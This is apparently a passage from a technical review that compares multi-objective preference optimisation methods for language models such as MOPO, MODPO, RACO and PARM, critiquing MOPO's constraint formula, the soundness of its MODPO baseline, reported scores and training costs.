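Every 500 steps, MOPO's practical algorithm resets the floor on the secondary objective to 99.95% of an earlier policy's estimated score, so the developer does not set an absolute standard. Over 10,000 steps, these reductions add up to about 1%. MOPO therefore mainly prevents the secondary objective from getting worse, which is of limited use if the starting model is already unsafe.

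At the same intervals, a recent policy replaces the reference model, so the penalty doesn't limit the total distance from the original model, as in SPO.

MOPO fine-tunes the policy on the stored responses, weighting each one by the exponential in the formula above. If a response appears in only one comparison, its estimated win probability is 0 or 1. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.08, a winner on the primary objective then gets about 270,000 times the weight of a loser with the same secondary label. Training on such data would be close to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners.

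Agnihotri and colleagues also want the floor to apply to a cautious estimate of the secondary objective, because estimates from limited data can be too optimistic. In their theory, they derive a lower bound by reweighting the data pessimistically. But the formula for their practical algorithm has a plus sign in the exponent where the theory has a minus, which turns the lower bound into an upper bound. If their code follows the printed formula, the floor is looser than they intended.

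In a test of the approach on answer length, Zephyr 7B was trained with a minimum and a maximum length, and its average answer length fell within the required range each time. With a penalty per token, by contrast, a developer has to find the right penalty by trial and error, because the formula for length-regularised DPO poorly predicts how much the length will change.

### MODPO's results in the MOPO experiments

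Unlike the RACO experiments, those by Agnihotri and colleagues included MODPO. The team trained five models and scored their outputs with public reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and summary quality. The table gives the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, in that order, with one standard deviation over five runs. PARM uses a single model for all weightings.

| Starting model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
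|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21 ± 0.04, 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.02, 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.05, 0.26 ± 0.03 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.35 ± 0.05, 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.03, 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.05, 0.41 ± 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 ± 0.04, 0.33 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.01, 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.02, 0.46 ± 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 ± 0.05, 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.03, 0.47 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.04, 0.47 ± 0.03 |
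| Zephyr 7B | 0.35 ± 0.01, 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.01, 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.02, 0.51 ± 0.03 |

MODPO scored lower than MOPO on both rewards for every model, as it did for the three other pairs of objectives tested. Some gaps are small enough to be chance, but the gap of 0.18 for Zephyr is not. MODPO did even worse with three objectives. On Zephyr, it scored 0.04 for helpfulness, −0.09 for humour and 0.08 for harmlessness, while MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. Even plain DPO trained only on preference pairs where the objectives agree beat MODPO there, with 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11.

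These would be damaging results if the MODPO baseline were sound, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- The appendix lists settings for a reinforcement learning step in MODPO, including the PPO algorithm. MODPO has no such step.
- Training took 5.7 hours for MODPO and 5.1 hours for RLHF, on the same number of workers. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO needed less than a third of RLHF's compute.
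- The settings for DPO, which the appendix attributes to Zhou and colleagues, have a maximum length of 64 tokens. Park and colleagues counted an average of about 80 tokens in HH's preferred answers, so this limit would cut off many of them.
- The appendix doesn't give the β that MODPO used in its loss or describe any tuning of it.

The baseline may have been a form of reinforcement learning, or MODPO trained on truncated answers. Either would explain poor scores even if the reward margin was not at fault.

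The main results also omit the KL divergence from the starting model. MOPO replaces its reference model during training, so it can move further from the starting model than MODPO, which keeps its reference model fixed. This could account for part of MOPO's higher reward.

The scoring seems more even-handed, since the same reward models judged every method. But MOPO is only partly independent of reward models here. HH has no human labels for humour, so a model must have supplied those preferences. The DPO baseline uses pairs preferred under both reward models, which also suggests that reward models produced the labels.

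The doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) reports the same comparison and adds a theoretical objection. It groups MODPO with methods that average the parameters of separately trained models, and proves that such averages can miss the optimal policy. This objection is valid for rewarded soups but not for MODPO, which trains a new policy for each weighting and never averages parameters.

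BeaverTails would allow a fairer test, because its pairs have labels for both objectives. One could train MODPO, weighted-loss DPO, RACO and MOPO on the same pairs, give each method the same tuning budget, and compare their Pareto fronts at equal KL divergence. Reporting results separately for pairs whose two labels conflict would also help, since the methods should differ most on those pairs.

### The cost of training again for each weighting

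Removing the auxiliary reward model saves at most one training run, and sometimes none, because public reward models exist for many objectives. Training a policy for every weighting can take far more compute. At the 4 GPU hours per model that Zhou and colleagues measured, the 21 weightings of three objectives in steps of 0.2 would take 84 GPU hours. RACO also trains a policy for each weighting, and it needs a separate gradient for each objective at every step.

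Another approach is to train one model for all weightings by giving it the weights as input. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) puts target scores in the prompt, so the user can change the balance without further training. PARM instead trains one reward model that takes the weights as input and guides the language model as it generates text. RiC, a baseline in the MOPO experiments, took 3.4 hours to train there on two workers. If MODPO's 5.7 hours on three workers were for one weighting, five weightings would take 28.5 hours.

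RiC and PARM still require scores or preferences for every objective during training. A single model must also represent a range of policies, which may be harder for a small network than representing one policy.

MOPO has a more limited version of the same idea. Its policies share one network but have a separate output layer for each choice of primary objective. The user picks a layer, and so has a few fixed choices instead of a continuous range. For Llama 3.1 8B, each additional output layer adds about half a billion parameters.

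MODPO could also train one model for all weightings, because the weights enter its loss as plain numbers. For each batch, the developer would draw a new weight vector, give it to the policy as an input, and compute the margin from the stored auxiliary scores. The labelled objective's weight would have to stay well above zero, since the loss divides by it.

### When an auxiliary reward is still useful

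Auxiliary rewards remain useful for objectives that have scores but no preference pairs. A developer can turn scores into labels, as RACO does when it labels the shorter summary the winner on conciseness. But a one-token difference in length then counts as much as a 50-token difference, while with a MODPO margin the 50-token difference counts 50 times as much.

The same applies to a toxicity classifier or a factuality checker. If the score is reliable and its size matters, a margin keeps information that a label loses, but a label may be safer if only the ranking is reliable.

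An auxiliary reward also helps when the preference data are labelled for only one objective. A company might have a public safety model and thousands of helpfulness comparisons from its own users, but no safety labels for those comparisons. MODPO can use the data as they are. RACO and MOPO would need safety labels, and if the safety model generated them, its mistakes would enter the training data anyway.
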